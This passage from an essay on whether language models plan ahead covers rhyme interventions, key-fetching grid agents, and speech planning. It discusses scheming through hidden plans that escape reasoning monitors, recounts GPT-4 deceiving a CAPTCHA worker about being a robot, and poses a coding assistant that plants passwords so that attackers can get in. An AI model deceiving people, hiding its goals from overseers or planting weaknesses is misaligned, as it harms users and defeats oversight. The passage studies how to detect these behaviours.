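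In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behavior may fit all three. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

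Their point about specifying the goal applies to couplets too. Haiku's goal could be to write "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it", or to finish a couplet. Interventions can rule out some descriptions of the goal, though several always remain. Suppressing "rabbit" led to another rhyme, "habit", so the model's behavior didn't depend on that one word. Injecting "green" produced a line that didn't rhyme, so the representation at the line break can override the rhyme.

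### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the fourth and fifth steps. The researchers had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The model did equally well when they rotated or mirrored the grid. This is a modest version of keeping a goal across situations, since the researchers supplied the goal each time.

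In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, which looks like choosing a means to an end. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its poor moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

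The test with the door can't distinguish a model that always fetches keys from one that fetches them to open doors, because both would fetch the key. This model ignored the useless key in 83% of runs, so a fixed habit can't be the main explanation, though habit seems to have played a part.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's next moves from its hidden states before it began its written reasoning. The probes predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. Guessing five identical moves would probably do better than random, because a path often continues in the same direction. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced the hidden states at every layer at once, so they haven't yet found a plan they can change on its own. The evidence for the later steps is therefore behavioral, and this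 task provides none for the second and third.

### Hidden plans and hidden goals

The safety concern is scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. Researchers have read models' written reasoning and caught them scheming. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that can plan without writing anything down might scheme without being caught this way, and they found that larger models are better at this kind of planning. Nainani and colleagues also warn that hidden planning could allow models to pursue unintended goals or conceal their reasoning.

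A scheming model needs to choose steps now for the sake of a later result, which is a good reason to study hidden planning. Planning a rhyme is a very small example of that ability. Scheming also requires a secret goal, and a couplet provides no evidence of one because the prompt asks for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen don't claim that it does. They saw little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models and recommend monitoring it as models grow.

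There are two reasons to expect more hidden planning in newer models than in the ones from the rhyme studies. First, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Second, Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model may gain more from planning when it learns by reinforcement from its own outputs, because it has to continue from the words it has already produced. A model that learns from existing text always receives the correct earlier words, so it can fail to predict "an" and still predict "accountant" correctly.

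Maar and colleagues give an example closer to the safety concern than rhyme. When earlier researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues infer that the answer was present before the reasoning and shaped it, as in forward and backward planning. But if the nudge is a suggestion in the prompt, the model can keep attending to it, just as it can attend to a rhyme word. To show that the answer worked as a plan, researchers would have to change the model's representation of it just before the reasoning begins, while leaving the prompt unchanged.

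A secret goal also might not correspond to any single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation. That requires finding a direction in the hidden states that represents the action, and they say little research has done this.

### How much a model can plan in one token

One skeptical argument starts from the fact that a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. Maar and colleagues quote Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who conclude that such a system can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. If a problem needs more steps as it gets bigger, a fixed number of steps will eventually be too few.

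This is right about large problems that a model has to solve within a single token, and the star puzzle showed how quickly models reach that limit, but it doesn't rule out a small plan. A long answer also allows much more computation than a short one, because the model runs again for every token. Maar and colleagues reply that simple, heuristic planning is enough for rhyme, and note that much simpler programs have written passable verse.

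Limited computation may make plans more useful. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an architecture for an agent with limited time to think, in which plans reduce how much further reasoning the agent has to do. A representation of "night" at the line break could do the same for a model, which would not have to reconsider every possible ending at each word.

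### How people plan their speech

Maar and colleagues also compare models with people, who are often poor at planning in general but still plan ahead when they speak. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, studied how upcoming words affect the current one in natural speech. One of their examples is "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail." Many verbs could follow "It's not against the law to", but the rest of the sentence makes "send" far more likely. They measure this influence as

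log [p(word | earlier and later words) / p(word | earlier words)].

The value for "send" is high in that sentence but low in "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", where the earlier words already suggest the verb.

Upadhye and Futrell applied the measure to slips in which a speaker says one word in place of another. Predictability from the earlier words made an erroneous choice more likely, while predictability from the later words made it less likely. They attribute the first effect to how easily a word comes to mind and the second to the speaker's goal. Both effects appear in ordinary speech, so a person planning a sentence also draws on words that past use has made easier to recall.

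The same measure could be useful for couplets. A model that knows the rhyme can predict each later word of "How I wonder what you are" almost with certainty from the earlier ones, so the ending adds little. In a new line that leads up to its rhyme, the ending should add more. But a high value wouldn't prove planning. The measure is symmetric, so it would be equally high if the model improvised a word and then chose an ending to suit it.

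*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) suggested that language models probably plan implicitly, in a less sophisticated way than people. The later rhyme interventions fit this view for some models. The comparison with people makes such planning more plausible but also less significant. People routinely prepare the end of a sentence as they speak, and we learn very little from this about what else they want.

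### Overstating and understating agency

Someone who mistakes recall for planning will overstate what a model can do. If a model writes a familiar sorting idiom or fetches a key out of habit, it may seem to have worked back from a result that didn't affect its choice. In an extreme case from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a program tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. A quarter of the time, its statement describes a trade and a cover-up, although neither coin affects the other.

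A model that recalls something could still be acting for an end. People follow remembered recipes and routes, and use set phrases to apologize or make a sale. A parent may recite "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" from memory to settle a child. Hearing only the song wouldn't reveal that purpose, and neither would studying how the parent remembers the words. A single task can also involve both memory and planning, as when small models used memorized connections to find new routes.

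An example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 shows how hard it can be to separate recall from planning. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then deceived the worker. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this a limited analogue of a communicative intention. People set the overall goal, but the model came up with the deception as a step towards it. The model may have learned this tactic from stories about machines that pass as human, but even then it used the tactic where it served the goal.

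*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* compares such cases to a person reading from a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script, not the reader. The paper concludes that even a mechanism that favors deception because it works doesn't show that the model is an agent in the deception. Poker programs have long bluffed because bluffing raises their expected winnings, an aim their programmers gave them. The script comparison helps in deciding where a strategy came from, but it is less useful for deciding how worried to be, because a model that can pick the right script for each new situation may do as much harm as one that invents its own.

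### What to expect from a model

The distinction matters when researchers need to predict where a behavior will appear next or want to remove it. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes leaves a password in its code. It may be repeating an insecure practice from its training data, or it may be leaving the password there so that an attacker can find it. The table shows how the two explanations would differ.

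| Change | Recalled habit | Planning towards a way in |
|---|---|---|
| Write the surrounding code in an unfamiliar style | The password appears less often | The password appears about as often |
| Make the password useless, but leave another possible weakness | The useless password may still appear | The other weakness appears |
| Remove the representation of the password | The password disappears, but different prompts may bring it back | The password disappears, but another weakness may replace it |

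Removing a representation can therefore fail in two ways. A memorized passage can survive the removal, and Huang and colleagues found that passages that seemed to be gone often came back when they altered the prompts. A plan can survive because the representation stood for only one way of reaching the goal, as when Haiku still rhymed without its representation of "rabbit". After trying to remove a behavior, researchers should test new prompts for surviving memories and look for different behavior that has the same result.

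The model could also be both recalling and planning, if it recalls a weakness in order to create a way in. It would then leave passwords in its code as long as they worked, and switch to another weakness it knew when they didn't. A search of the training data would find each weakness, but only the second test in the table would show that the model was choosing between them for a purpose.
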